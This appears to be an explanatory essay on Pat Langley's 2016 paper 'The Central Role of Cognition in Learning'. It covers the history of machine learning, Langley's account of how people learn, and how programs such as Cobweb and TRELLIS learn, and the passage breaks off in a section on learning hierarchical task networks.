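# Pat Langley's "The Central Role of Cognition in Learning" (2016)

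## What is the paper, and what was it reacting to?

"The Central Role of Cognition in Learning" is a 2016 paper by Pat Langley, a researcher in artificial intelligence (AI) and cognitive science, published in *Advances in Cognitive Systems*. In *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, a talk on AI's debt to psychology, Langley cites the paper for the claim that early machine learning programs acquired cognitive structures, such as concepts and rules, rather than tuning statistical parameters. The claim is part of a position Langley has defended since the 1980s, that people learn from one experience at a time, use what they already know to interpret it, and learn while reasoning and solving problems. On this view, researchers who want machines with the range of human intelligence should build machines that learn in the same way.

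The title reverses that of an earlier paper, "The Central Role of Learning in Cognition", which Langley wrote with Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, for a 1980 symposium whose papers Anderson (1981) edited. Langley and Simon claimed that intelligent behavior depends on learning. The 2016 title implies that learning also depends on cognition, meaning knowledge, reasoning and problem solving.

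Langley directs the Institute for the Study of Learning and Expertise in Palo Alto, California. According to the biographical page *Pat Langley*, he developed some of the first programs for scientific discovery. He was the founding editor of two journals, *Machine Learning* (1986) and *Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2012). He largely shared the aims of the young field of machine learning when he started the first journal, but had concluded that the field had abandoned them by the time he started the second.

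### The basic concepts

A cognitive structure is a discrete piece of knowledge that a learner can store, retrieve and combine with others. One example is the rule that adding the same number to both sides of an equation leaves it true. A pupil who knows this rule can apply it to new equations, and can combine it with a similar rule about dividing both sides to solve 3x − 6 = 9.

Statistical learning here means adjusting a model's numerical parameters to fit regularities in a large set of examples. To predict house prices, a program might start from the formula price = w × area + b and change w and b until its predictions are as close as possible to the prices in ten thousand recorded sales. *The New Associationism* (2026), a paper on the lessons of deep learning, describes machine learning in much the same way, as finding and exploiting statistical patterns in data, and reports that this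 style of learning now dominates AI. It defines learning in general more broadly, as any computational process that uses input data to improve performance.

Incremental learning processes experiences one at a time, as they arrive, while the learner continues to act. Batch learning processes a whole collection of examples together. Suppose a commuter wants to know how long the bus takes. If n rides have averaged m minutes and the next takes x minutes, the new average is m + (x − m)/(n + 1). An incremental learner makes this correction after every ride, so it has an estimate to use the next morning and doesn't need to keep a log. A batch learner logs the rides for a year and only then computes the average, which comes out the same.

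The running average is just a number, so the example also shows that a learner can be incremental without acquiring any cognitive structure. Conversely, a program can process a large batch of examples and produce a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a person can read. Langley's objections to batch processing and to parameter tuning therefore need separate arguments.

Heuristic search means solving a problem by trying possible steps, with rules of thumb to decide which to try first. Simon and Allen Newell proposed it as an account of human problem solving after studying people who thought aloud as they worked. The rules of thumb matter because, as Langley notes, a solver usually cannot try every possibility. Langley's early program BACON, which he described in a 1981 article on the discovery of physical laws, used such rules to look for regularities in tables of measurements.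 One rule was to examine the ratio of two quantities if they rise together, and another was to examine their product if one rises while the other falls. For example, BACON could be given the distance D of three planets from the Sun (with the Earth's distance as 1) and the time P in years that each takes to complete one orbit.

| Planet | D | P | D/P | D²/P | D³/P² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
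| Mars | 1.52 | 1.88 | 0.81 | 1.23 | 1.00 |
| Jupiter | 5.20 | 11.86 | 0.44 | 2.28 | 1.00 |

D and P rise together, so the search first tries D/P. This ratio falls as D rises, so the search multiplies it by D to get D²/P. D²/P rises as D/P falls, so the search multiplies these two terms and gets D³/P², which is the same for all three planets. From three rows of data, the search has found Kepler's third law of planetary motion, which someone can state and use elsewhere.

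### Langley's complaint, 1986 to 2012

When *Machine Learning* began, most of the field worked in roughly this spirit. In the journal's opening editorial, *On Machine Learning*, Langley (1986) described a bias towards symbolic representations over numerical ones and towards heuristic methods over algorithms with guarantees. He placed the field closer to AI and cognitive science than to pattern recognition, the older study of how to sort data such as images into classes. The first issue did include work on methods that need a lot of data, in Ross Quinlan's survey of decision-tree learning. It also included a paper on explanation-based learning, in which a program uses prior knowledge to analyze a single example and learn as much as it can from it. Langley also replied to readers who feared that a specialized journal would fragment AI. He argued that the field would have to stay integrated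 because nobody could study learning in isolation from work on representation and performance, but he reported in later papers that it had not.

A second editorial from the same year, *Human and Machine Learning* (Langley, 1986), contains the first full argument for using human learning as a guide. Langley described research in the field as a heuristic search through a vast space of possible learning methods. Knowledge of a domain makes search easier, and psychologists know some of how humans, who are very capable learners, learn, including that they do so incrementally. Langley argued that researchers should use this knowledge to decide which methods to explore.

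Langley's best example was EPAM, Edward Feigenbaum's program from the early 1960s, which modeled how people memorize nonsense syllables. EPAM reproduced several laws that experimenters had found, including how recall depends on an item's position in a list. It used a discrimination network, a tree of tests that sorts each item to its place in memory. The network influenced a later program called CLS, which led to Quinlan's ID3, a well-known system for learning decision trees. ID3's history shows that a psychological model can give engineers a useful method, but since ID3 belongs to the data-intensive tradition, it doesn't show that machines must learn as people do.

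In 1986, Langley called the modeling of people a minority interest and conceded that some of machine learning's greatest practical achievements came from nonincremental methods, which were "clearly poor models of human learning". He added that airplanes are terrible imitations of birds, but that there are excellent reasons to use them. His argument at this stage was a rule of thumb that gave researchers a promising place to search for methods. Its value depended on how many good methods lay elsewhere.

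Eleven years later, in *Machine Learning for Intelligent Systems*, an invited talk at the AAAI conference on AI, Langley (1997) reported that researchers were using a wider range of methods on a narrower range of tasks. In 1986 most had recognized only certain methods, mainly those that learned logical rules or decision trees. By 1996 they also accepted neural networks, methods that store past cases, and probabilistic models. But most of them now studied either simple classification, where a program learns from labeled examples to assign new items to classes, or simple reactive behavior, where an agent learns from delayed rewards which action to take next. Fifteen years earlier, researchers had put considerable effort into learning for language, planning and perception. Langley acknowledged that specialists in those areas were using learning more than ever, but they too were reducing their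 problems to classification, for instance by training a program to pick the right sense of a word from its context.

Langley's 1997 complaint went beyond batch processing, since an agent that learns from rewards as it acts already learns incrementally. He saw too little learning inside systems that also plan, parse or reason. His first counterexample was CHILL, a program by Zelle and Mooney that learns to parse sentences. CHILL begins with parsing rules so general that they accept many ungrammatical sentences. It compares what each rule does with the correct parses of its training sentences, collects the legal and illegal uses as positive and negative examples, and learns narrower rules that allow only the legal uses. CHILL produced results comparable to those of statistical parsers on the same collections of sentences, but it still needed training sentences that people had parsed by hand.

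The talk also criticized the field's focus on induction, the step from many cases to a general rule. Astronomers who observed the first pulsar used what they knew of stars and physics to build a model of that one puzzling object, without waiting for a thousand more. Langley found very little research on this kind of learning in "a field obsessed with induction". He suggested training graduate students more broadly and finding reviewers who would favor ambitious work over quick results on simple tasks. He expected such reviewers to be hard to find, since many reviewers were recent graduates trained to believe in the narrow approach.

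By 2011 Langley was building a community outside the mainstream. He returned to the subject in *The changing science of machine learning* (2011), an editorial for the journal he had founded, and organized a symposium on "advances in cognitive systems" the same year. EIS's *Report on the AAAI Fall Symposium on Advances in Cognitive Systems* (2011), an attendee's account, cites that editorial for Langley's reasons for rethinking the goals of AI. Langley's opening talk set out an alternative program that emphasized high-level cognition, structured representations, whole systems instead of components, ideas from human cognition, and exploratory research. The symposium drew 76 registrants.

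Langley named and justified the enterprise in his 2012 essay "The Cognitive Systems Paradigm", in the first volume of *Advances in Cognitive Systems*. AI had begun as an attempt to understand and reproduce the full range of human intelligence. Langley argued that mainstream AI "has largely abandoned this goal" (quoted in Nirenburg and Clark, 2017, *Editorial Introduction to the Special Articles in the Winter Issue*), so the research that still pursued it needed a new name. Ronald Brachman and Zachary Lemnios had already promoted the phrase "cognitive systems" in 2002 for a funding initiative at DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department.

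The 2016 paper therefore appeared in a journal whose founder and readers already accepted much of its premise. Those readers were few, and the McCormick School of Engineering reported just over 50 researchers and students at that year's conference (*NU Hosts Fourth Annual Conference on Advances in Cognitive Systems*, 2016). Langley later took a stronger version of his 1986 case back to a general AI audience. In *The Computational Gauntlet of Human-Like Learning*, Langley (2022) argued that reproducing seven characteristics of human learning in machines would offer better ways to acquire expertise than "statistical induction over massive training sets". In the 1986 editorial he had recommended human learning as a source of ideas, but in 2022 he made a testable prediction about which approach works better.

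### Why the field moved

In *Intelligent Behavior in Humans and Machines*, Langley attributes the change to four causes: the commercial success of "niche" AI, which drew attention to narrow problems; faster processors and larger memories, which favored blind search and statistical schemes; an obsession with quantitative metrics, which encouraged contests between programs on standard problems; and formalist habits from computer science, which favored simple tasks where a researcher can prove that a method is optimal. According to EIS, he called this last cause "theorem envy" in 2011. In a footnote to the 1997 talk, he points to more concrete causes: the UCI repository, a public collection of datasets that made classification experiments very easy; corporate interest in data mining; and the mathematical elegance of the leading technique for learning from rewards.

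Independent histories support this outline. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, a historical column in Communications of the ACM, confirms that the dominant approaches in AI from the 1960s to the 1980s were not based on statistics or probability. It adds that neural networks did not at first drive the turn to probabilistic methods. In the lecture *The History of Machine Learning*, Mitchell (2026), the Carnegie Mellon computer scientist who co-wrote the 1986 paper on explanation-based learning, dates the arrival of statistics in the field to the 1990s and early 2000s. Statistics and machine learning grew close enough that the statistician Larry Wasserman, in *Rise of the Machines*, defined both as the science of learning from data.

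The histories disagree with Langley about whether the causes did harm. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook with a historical account of the field, agrees that machine learning came to resemble pattern recognition again only in the late 1980s, and that the UCI repository, which David Aha created as a graduate student, had a large part in what followed. Researchers had long split data into training and test sets, but reusing the same datasets as shared benchmarks was new, and the book puts such benchmarks at the center of the recent progress in deep learning. On this account, the benchmarks Langley regarded as a distraction helped drive the field's success. He had also helped to start the practice. In 1988 he wrote an editorial urging more performance testing, and *Pat Langley* describes him as an early champion of experimental studies and real-world applications. His later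 objection is easier to defend as a complaint about which tasks researchers chose to measure than about measurement itself.

His four causes also leave out the simplest explanation, that researchers adopted statistical methods because they worked. Mitchell gives roughly this explanation in the lecture transcript *The History of Machine Learning with Tom Mitchell*, where he says that people tried for fifty years to write intelligent programs by hand, then discovered that training them was much easier and more successful. This is a good argument against hand-written expert systems, but a weaker one against Langley, who had wanted machines to learn all along and disagreed about what they should learn. Explaining why parameter tuning overtook the learning of rules and concepts would require comparing the two on the same tasks. Langley reported only one such comparison in 1997, in which CHILL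 did about as well as statistical parsers.

Such a comparison may not be able to settle the whole dispute. Nello Cristianini, a computer scientist at the University of Bristol, examined the contents of AI's longest-running conference series and analyzed the turn to data-driven methods as a paradigm shift in Thomas Kuhn's sense. In such a shift, a community replaces its values along with its assumptions. A researcher who values accuracy on a shared test and one who values a complete agent that perceives, plans and converses can disagree about whether the same classifier is progress towards AI.

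## How do people learn, according to Langley?

Langley measures machines against human learners, so he needs an account of how people learn, which he bases on how they think. In the talk that cites the 2016 paper, he describes thinking as creating and manipulating symbol structures, which are organized sets of mental symbols comparable to a sentence or a list. People solve unfamiliar problems by heuristic search through these structures. According to the talk, early learning programs built on these ideas.

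If thought operates on discrete cognitive structures, as the 2016 paper claims, a learner improves by adding a structure or repairing one. The learner discovers what is missing by failing to solve a problem or understand something, then uses existing knowledge to decide what to add. A program that learns this way must be able to reason and solve problems before it can learn much, unlike one that fits a formula to house prices.

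Langley's most explicit list of the features of human learning dates from 2022, so it may differ in detail from the 2016 paper. Langley names six features in a 2022 workshop abstract, although the conference paper it summarizes gives seven.

### Six features of human learning

Two of the six concern what people know and how they use it. Expertise consists of modular cognitive structures, and people compose these structures as they act, retrieving the relevant ones and combining them to suit the situation. Langley (2017), in *Progress and Challenges in Research on Cognitive Architectures*, explains how composition works in most cognitive architectures, which are computational theories of the parts of the mind that stay the same across tasks. Long-term memory holds general knowledge, and short-term memory holds current beliefs and goals. When the contents of short-term memory match a rule's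 conditions, the rule adds something new to short-term memory, which may satisfy another rule's conditions. A cook can follow an unfamiliar recipe this way, by chaining together steps from familiar ones.

Three more features describe the process of learning. People acquire expertise piecemeal, one structure after another, until they cover a domain. They learn incrementally, from one experience at a time. They also use what they know to interpret each experience. Acquiring one structure can take several experiences, so learning piecemeal is different from learning incrementally. A driver might need several skids, each on a different day, to learn one rule about braking on ice.

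The last feature is speed, since people acquire and refine each structure from a small number of cases.

| Feature | People, according to Langley | Typical statistical learning |
|---|---|---|
| Modular structures | Add or change a discrete concept, rule or skill | Adjusts numerical parameters that many predictions share |
| Composition | Retrieve several structures and combine them to suit the task | Applies one fitted model to each new input |
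| Piecemeal acquisition | Learn one structure, then another | Changes many parameters together to improve the overall fit |
| One experience at a time | Learn from each experience while continuing to act | Processes a large collection of examples before use |
| Guidance by knowledge | Interpret new experiences with what they already know | Starts from a general-purpose model with arbitrary parameters |
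| Rapid learning | Need a few cases for each structure | Needs thousands of cases or more |

The right-hand column describes common practice, but there are exceptions. Some statistical programs learn as they act, and engineers can start training a neural network from the parameters it learned on an earlier task.

Researchers outside Langley's circle agree that people need few examples. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (2016) notes that children may need to see only a few hairbrushes or pineapples before they largely grasp the concept. By comparison, a standard dataset for training programs to read handwritten digits contains 6,000 examples of each digit. The same paper reports that children learn nine or ten new words a day, or more than 3,000 a year, from when they begin to speak until the end of high school. In *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning*, Weitekamp, MacLellan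 and colleagues (2025) say that people generally need tens of examples, while deep learning needs tens of thousands.

### Why a few examples are enough

In his abstract, Langley attributes rapid learning to piecemeal, incremental and knowledge-guided processing, but doesn't explain the connection. Langley (2022), in *Constraints on Theories of Open-World Learning*, explains most of it by inductive bias, which is whatever restricts the hypotheses a learner considers or the order in which the learner considers them. A learner with a stronger bias usually needs fewer cases, and existing expertise is a strong bias.

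Existing knowledge can reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Suppose a learner starts with 1,024 possible rules, and each example eliminates half of those that remain. The learner needs ten examples to find the right rule, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024. If existing knowledge eliminates all but eight rules at the start, three examples are enough, because 2³ = 8.

Piecemeal learning mainly saves effort. Suppose someone has to learn ten rules, with eight candidates for each. Learning them one at a time means considering 80 candidates, while learning them all at once means considering 8¹⁰ combinations, more than a billion. However, if each example again halves the possibilities, the learner needs thirty examples either way.

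Incremental learning helps people learn from few examples only indirectly, by letting them interpret today's experience with what they learned yesterday. By itself, it doesn't reduce the number of examples they need, as the commuter's running average showed. Prior knowledge is therefore the main factor in Langley's explanation, and the small number of examples doesn't include the experience people needed to acquire that knowledge.

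A strong bias can also mislead. If the right rule isn't among the eight remaining candidates, no number of examples will lead the learner to it. Langley accepts a version of this point, since he calls existing expertise a reliable guide provided the environment changes piecemeal.

People make the kinds of mistakes that incremental, knowledge-guided learning would produce. A learner who weighs all the evidence together reaches the same conclusion whatever order it came in. But people are prone to anchoring, in which early evidence keeps too much influence, and to garden-pathing, in which early evidence leads them to an interpretation that later evidence contradicts. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) presents a model that reproduces both effects. The model represents its hypotheses as small programs that mix natural language with computer code,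 and it revises them as data arrive. Older probabilistic models and large language models (LLMs), which are neural networks trained to predict text, did worse when used alone. They failed at the task, behaved unlike people or needed excessive computation. This is good evidence that people revise discrete structures step by step. But the successful model also relies on an LLM to guide its revisions, so it doesn't support a purely symbolic account.

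### An illustration: learning to solve equations

Langley's 2022 conference paper uses two domains, mathematics and driving, to show people learning effectively. The following example is invented to illustrate his account.

A pupil has to solve 3x + 5 = 20. She knows that 3x means three times x, that she may do the same thing to both sides of an equation, and that dividing by 3 undoes multiplying by 3. She has never solved an equation with both a multiplier and an added number.

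1. She wants x alone on the left, sees a 3 beside it, and subtracts 3 from both sides. This gives 3x + 2 = 17, which is true but no closer to a solution.
2. She is stuck and asks herself why. Subtraction removes a number that someone has added, but the 3 multiplies x. The added number was 5.
3. She goes back and subtracts 5 from both sides, which gives 3x = 15. She then divides by 3 and gets x = 5.
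4. She stores a rule: if the goal is to get x alone and a number is added to the x term, subtract that number from both sides.
5. When she meets 2x + 7 = 15, she applies the rule at once and gets 2x = 8, then divides and gets x = 4.

The student uses problem solving when she tries a step and compares the result with her goal. When the step fails, she learns that she lacks a rule. She uses reasoning to explain the failure, and the explanation determines how general the new rule should be. It doesn't depend on the number being 5, so she can store a rule about any added number after a single equation. She uses prior knowledge throughout, since she couldn't have explained the failure without knowing what 3x means. On the second problem, she combines the new rule with her old one about division. She still has to learn another rule for equations like 3x − 6 = 9, where the number is subtracted.

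A statistical learner could acquire the same ability from thousands of equations paired with their solutions. The examples would have to vary enough for it to distinguish the role of the multiplier from that of the added number, but it would not need an explanation of why subtracting 3 fails.

The example favors Langley because the pupil already knows enough to work out the rule, so learning it mostly saves her from working it out again. *Decomposed Inductive Procedure Learning* criticizes many cognitive systems for treating all learning like this. Their designers build in the knowledge needed to plan a solution, and the programs then "learn" only shortcuts through reasoning they could already do. Students also acquire entirely new abilities from instruction and practice, quickly but with errors at first. A pupil who didn't know what 3x meant would have to guess a rule from worked examples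 and might well guess wrong. Langley's list allows for this, since it includes refining structures as well as acquiring them, but the more a pupil has to guess, the less her prior knowledge can explain how quickly she learns.

### Evidence from students learning to program

*Problem Solving and Learning* (Anderson, 1993) gives the best psychological support for the piecemeal part of Langley's account. John Anderson, a psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University, modeled skills as sets of production rules, each pairing a condition with an action, like the pupil's rule about added numbers. In his theory, a learner who has no adequate rule for a situation looks for a similar example, works by analogy to it, and so forms a rule for later use. Learning therefore happens during problem solving, as Langley claims, but Anderson's learner turns to an example when stuck, whereas the imaginary pupil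 worked out an explanation.

Anderson's group tested the theory with computer tutors, including one for the programming language LISP. The tutor contained the rules a competent student would use and matched each step a real student took to one of them. The researchers could therefore count a student's errors on each rule the first time the student needed it, the second time, and so on. They collected data from more than 100 students working on more than 100 problems.

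Students improved dramatically between the first and second use of a rule, and slowly after that. When the researchers grouped the same behavior by surface categories, such as writing variables, they found no orderly improvement. Students also didn't tend to learn similar rules at similar rates, which suggests that they learned each rule separately. Anderson estimated that a modest one-semester LISP course requires about 500 rules, and concluded that the skill appeared to be "nothing more than the sum of these rules".

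These results directly support modularity and piecemeal acquisition. The large gain after one use also fits Langley's claim about the speed of learning, although Anderson warned that this gain depends on how one averages the data and on assumptions about scale. The evidence is limited because the researchers chose the rules in advance and designed the teaching around them. Their rules described learning better than surface categories did, but other ways of dividing up the skill might do as well. The students were also learning a formal subject with explicit instruction, where rules are most likely to describe learning well.

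Anderson's data also show a slower kind of learning. After the first use, errors and solution times fall roughly according to a power law, P = AN⁻ᵇ, where P is the number of errors or the time taken, N is the amount of practice, and A and b are constants. If b were 0.5, each halving of the errors would take four times as much practice. Anderson explains the curve by a numerical strength that each rule gains with practice, and argues that this strength controls the rate of learning. He also cites an estimate that people need ten years to reach a master's level in most professions. Learning can therefore be called "rapid" when people acquire a single structure, but not when they become experts.

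Langley knows this evidence but gives it less weight. In the 2017 paper, he describes gradual statistical learning as mainly a background process that evaluates structures after a person has created them from very few experiences. He adds that rats, pigeons and insects also learn this way, and infers that such learning contributes little to intelligence. This inference is weak. Anderson believes that other primates share the basic human method of problem solving, which is to find the largest difference between the present situation and the goal and look for an action that reduces it. By Langley's reasoning, problem solving would then also have only a minor role in intelligence.

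### Learning by exposure

People also seem to learn a great deal without solving problems or reasoning about what they hear or see. Niels Taatgen, an AI researcher at the University of Groningen, points out that children seem to acquire their native language just by being exposed to it, while learning a second language takes more explicit effort. Taatgen concludes in *Cognitive Architectures* that different kinds of learning often need different mechanisms. People can learn something from a single exposure through explicit reasoning, while the mechanisms closest to neural networks need huge numbers of repetitions.

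Taatgen's argument also applies to how people learn quickly. In experiments by Cole and colleagues, participants received a new three-part instruction on every trial. For example, "same, sweet, left index" meant that they should press the left index finger if two words, such as "grape" and "apple", named things that were both sweet or both not sweet. Each part of the instruction had four options, so there were 64 possible tasks. Taatgen's model of this experiment assembles a new task from a few abilities, such as judging an attribute or pressing a finger. It learns the task in one shot only because it already has those abilities, and Taatgen thinks that in people such abilities depend on slower learning at lower levels.

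This is a problem for any theory in which knowledge guides all learning. If people always need existing structures to acquire new ones, the first structures must be innate or come from some other kind of learning. Taatgen makes the same complaint about two leading cognitive architectures, which build new rules from existing rules of the same kind and leave the origin of the first ones unexplained.

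Langley can reply that he is explaining intelligence, not everything the brain learns. In the talk, he defines intelligence by high-level abilities such as complex reasoning, and excludes recognizing familiar objects and executing motor skills, which people share with dogs and cats. This answers one of Taatgen's examples, the cells in the visual cortex that learn to detect patterns of light. The reply narrows the theory, but a theory of reasoning can reasonably take perception as given.

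This reply doesn't cover first-language learning. Langley lists using natural language among the high-level abilities, with reading stories and holding long conversations as examples, and dogs and cats do neither. In 1986, he named first-language acquisition as perhaps the most obvious area in need of computational models of learning. He therefore has to explain it, and the evidence only partly supports his view.

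Children's errors support Langley's account. As he noted in 1986, children go through a stage of saying "foots" and "runned". They are unlikely to have picked up these forms from adults, so the errors suggest that they have learned a general rule and are applying it too widely. Taatgen agrees that neurons aren't the best level at which to model how children learn the past tense. Children also learn words rapidly, which fits the account, and they learn incrementally, since they hear one sentence at a time and talk while they are still learning.

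But children recover from these errors gradually, and also take time to master small words such as "the", without anything like the pupil's deliberate search for an explanation. Langley could call a child's attempt to work out what an adult means a kind of problem solving. According to Anderson, Allen Newell regarded all higher-level cognition as problem solving, with routine activities differing only in how much search they involve. But learning by exposure would also count as problem solving under such a broad definition, and the claim that people learn through problem solving would rule out very little. If the term has its ordinary meaning, the claim fits a pupil learning algebra much better than a child learning to talk.

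## How can a machine be built to learn this way, and how well does it do?

Several working programs learn in roughly the way Langley describes. The best studied is Cobweb, which Douglas Fisher introduced in *Machine Learning* in 1987. Cobweb forms concepts from a stream of uncategorized objects, so it learns by exposure. Other programs learn to solve problems and need more knowledge to start with.

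### How Cobweb forms concepts

Cobweb describes each object by attributes and values, such as "color: blue" and "shape: square". It stores what it learns in a concept hierarchy, a tree of categories from general to specific, with individual objects at the bottom. Each category has a table of how often each value occurs among its members.

Lian, Varma and MacLellan (2024), in *Cobweb*, set out the learning procedure. A new object enters at the top of the tree. At each category it reaches, the program compares four ways of fitting it in:

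- add the object to the subcategory that suits it best
- create a new subcategory for it
- merge the two most suitable subcategories and put the object in the result
- split the most suitable subcategory, moving that category's own subcategories up a level

After adding or merging, the program moves down into the chosen category and compares the options again. After splitting, it compares the options again at the same level. After creating a category, it stops. Merging and splitting help it repair a tree distorted by an unlucky order of examples.

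The program chooses the option with the highest category utility, which measures how much knowing an object's class helps someone guess its values. For n classes, the classic formula is:

CU = (1/n) Σₖ P(Cₖ) [Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ | Cₖ)² − Σᵢ Σⱼ P(Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ)²]

P(Cₖ) is the share of objects in class k, and Aᵢ = Vᵢⱼ means that attribute i has value j. The squares come from guessing each value as often as it occurs. A value of probability p is then guessed with probability p, and the guess is right with probability p, so the chance of guessing that value correctly is p². The first double sum is therefore the expected number of correct guesses for someone who knows the class, and the second is the expected number for someone who doesn't.

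Suppose Cobweb has one class of two blue squares and another of two red circles, and a blue triangle arrives. Three of the five objects are now blue and two are red; two are squares, two are circles and one is a triangle. Without knowing an object's class, the expected number of correct guesses about its color and shape is (0.6² + 0.4²) + (0.4² + 0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.88. If the triangle joins the blue class, all the members of that class are blue and two thirds are squares, so the expected number for that class is 1 + (2/3)² + (1/3)² = 1.556. The class holds 0.6 of the objects and contributes 0.6 × (1.556 − 0.88) = 0.405. The red class contributes 0.4 × (2 − 0.88) = 0.448, and the average of the two contributions is 0.427.

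| Where the triangle goes | Blue class | Red class | New class | Total | Category utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue class | 0.405 | 0.448 | – | 0.853 | 0.427 |
| New class | 0.448 | 0.448 | 0.224 | 1.120 | 0.373 |
| Red class | 0.448 | 0.139 | – | 0.587 | 0.293 |

Giving the triangle its own class produces the highest total, but it scores lower than adding the triangle to the blue class, only because the formula divides by the number of classes. Without that division, Cobweb would tend to give every distinct object its own class. The other two options also score lower, since merging would leave a single class, which scores zero, and splitting the blue class would only separate two identical squares. Cobweb therefore puts the triangle in the blue class and, one level down, creates one subclass for the squares and another for the triangle. It can then predict that a blue object whose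 shape is hidden is a square.

Singaravadivelan and Langley (2026), in *A Unified Account of Concepts and Chunks*, describe Cobweb's learning as partly statistical, since each object changes the counts, and partly structural, since the program also creates and rearranges categories. Cobweb therefore doesn't fall neatly on either side of the contrast between cognitive structures and statistics, and Langley can't be objecting to all use of probabilities. The house-price program differs from Cobweb because its formula keeps the same form no matter how many sales it processes.

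Cobweb also imitates human judgments fairly well. Lian and colleagues tested this with a 1978 experiment by Medin and Schaffer, in which people learned to sort nine geometric figures into two categories and then classified those nine and seven new ones. Cobweb's classification probabilities correlated with people's at 0.77 when the program predicted from the most specific level of its tree, and at 0.71 when it predicted from a more general one. The test was small, though, because the figures varied on only four attributes with two values each.

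### Images and forgetting

A neural network that learns one task and then another often forgets the first almost completely, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Barari, Lian and MacLellan (2024), in *Incremental Concept Formation over Visual Images Without Catastrophic Forgetting*, tested whether Cobweb avoids it. Their version, Cobweb/4V, stores the average and spread of each pixel's brightness for every category, and combines up to 300 categories to make a prediction. They compared it with a simple network with one hidden layer and a small convolutional network, a type designed for images. All three learned from the standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, and the table gives their average accuracy over ten runs on 10,000 other digits.

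| Learner | After 1,000 images | After 60,000 images |
|---|---|---|
| Cobweb/4V | 80.2% | 95.1% |
| Simple network | 78.7% | 95.1% |
| Convolutional network | 85.4% | 97.4% |

Barari and colleagues conclude that Cobweb/4V needs less data than the convolutional network. It learned faster at first, but the network had overtaken it by the thousandth image. The network's design gives it a useful bias toward small local patterns such as edges. The result fits Langley's view that a strong bias makes learning faster, although here the bias came from an engineer rather than from the learner's earlier experience. Cobweb can also use features from a neural network. *CobwebTM* (2026), for example, sorts documents by numerical descriptions from a language model.

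Cobweb/4V did much better in the test of forgetting. The first batch of training data contained every image of one digit and 600 images of each of the others, and the next nine batches left that digit out. At the end, Cobweb/4V still recognized 93.7% of the test images of that digit, while the accuracy of the ordinary networks had fallen almost to zero. Networks that kept retraining on 1,000 stored images from earlier batches forgot more slowly, but still ended with lower accuracy than Cobweb/4V.

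In *Explaining Robustness to Catastrophic Forgetting Through Incremental Concept Formation*, Barari, Kim and MacLellan (2025) investigated why Cobweb forgets only gradually, using images of digits, clothing, everyday objects and medical scans. They first fixed the shape of Cobweb's tree so it could no longer merge or split categories. Accuracy fell, but forgetting remained gradual. This also weakens the suspicion that Cobweb remembers only because it stores every image, since the bottom categories of the fixed tree no longer matched single images. They then built a neural network that imitated Cobweb and varied how much of it changed with each example, which made no substantial difference.

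The rule for updating the numbers had the largest effect. Each category in Cobweb/4V keeps running averages like the commuter's, so old examples count as much as new ones. The neural imitation instead moved its numbers a fixed fraction of the way toward each new example. As a result, recent examples gradually erased older ones, and its accuracy on the chosen class fell sharply.

This finding is awkward for Langley because, although building and rearranging structures made Cobweb more accurate, its memory depended mainly on a statistical rule that needs no cognitive structures. Barari and colleagues suggest that neural networks could adopt a similar rule, making smaller changes as evidence accumulates.

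Statistical learning may also arrive at similar concepts. In *Diffusion Models and Concept Formation*, Wang, Singaravadivelan and MacLellan (2026) compared Cobweb with a diffusion model, a neural network that generates images by removing noise step by step. They recovered a hierarchy of typical images from the network and matched its middle level to Cobweb's. On images of digits and clothing, matched concepts were three to seven times closer in the classes they covered than randomly paired ones. Cobweb's tree is easier to inspect and grows one example at a time, but Wang and colleagues say diffusion models scale better.

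### Words and sentences

*Efficient Induction of Language Models via Probabilistic Concept Formation* (MacLellan, Matsakis and Langley, 2022) first applied Cobweb to language, treating a word and its neighbors as an object to categorize. *Incremental and Data-Efficient Concept Formation to Support Masked Word Prediction* (Lian, Baglodi and MacLellan, 2024) then tested a version called Cobweb/4L on 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five options to fill it. In one sentence, the program must choose whether an orphaned bachelor is "crying", "instantaneously", "residing", "matched" or "walking" alone in London.

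Cobweb/4L learned from about a third of a collection of Sherlock Holmes stories and chose correctly 38.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Word2Vec, an older and simpler neural method, scored 34.3% with the same training data. BERT, a larger neural language model, scored 31.3% after training on all the stories.

These are weak baselines. BERT's designers trained it on more than three billion words, but here it was trained from scratch with one pass through the stories. Lian and colleagues ran the comparison with a single random ordering of the data and call it preliminary. Cobweb's best score came from a weighted combination of 3,000 categories. When it used only one category for each prediction, as earlier versions did, it scored between 19% and 24%. Combining thousands of categories improves accuracy, but it doesn't closely match Langley's account of a person retrieving a few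 relevant structures.

Cobweb cannot represent how parts form a whole, as words form a phrase. Singaravadivelan and Langley address this with TRELLIS, which keeps two linked hierarchies. One groups phrases by their parts, and the other groups words and phrases by their surroundings. They tested TRELLIS on artificial grammars with 11 to 39 words in most conditions. They trained it on 320 sentences, each correctly divided into phrases, then tested whether it could parse new legal sentences and avoid producing illegal ones. Both error rates fell to 20% almost immediately and later to low percentages.

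TRELLIS learned quickly, but every training sentence came with its structure marked, which is help that children don't get. It also accepts a possible phrase only if it can place it in a category with more than 30 recorded cases, more than the "small number" Langley attributes to people. The experiments included no rival system. Singaravadivelan and Langley do not claim that TRELLIS competes with language models at their current scale, and they leave natural text for future work.

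### Learning to break problems into parts

For problem solving, Langley favors hierarchical task networks (HTNs). An HTN is a set of methods, each of which breaks a task into subtasks and has conditions for its use. A method for delivering a parcel might be to load it onto a truck, drive to the destination and unload it, with the condition that a truck is already at the parcel's location. Driving to the destination may have methods of its own, and the planner keeps breaking tasks down until it reaches basic actions.

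Langley (2025), in *Learning Hierarchical Task Knowledge for Planning*, explains the benefit as a reduction in search. With b choices at each of d steps, there are up to bᵈ possible paths, so three choices over 12 steps give 3¹² = 531,441. If the planner knows how to divide the problem into three independent subproblems of four steps, each has 3⁴ = 81 paths, or 243 in all.

The saving depends on knowing a good division. A planner that has to look for one may try many that don't lead to a solution, and Langley warns that this can take more work than searching the original problem. In this example, trying 2,187 divisions at 243 paths each would cancel the saving.

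People can write HTNs by hand, but the work is slow and prone to error. A program that learns them needs the relations that describe a situation, the actions with their effects, and some sample solutions. Langley divides its job into three steps:

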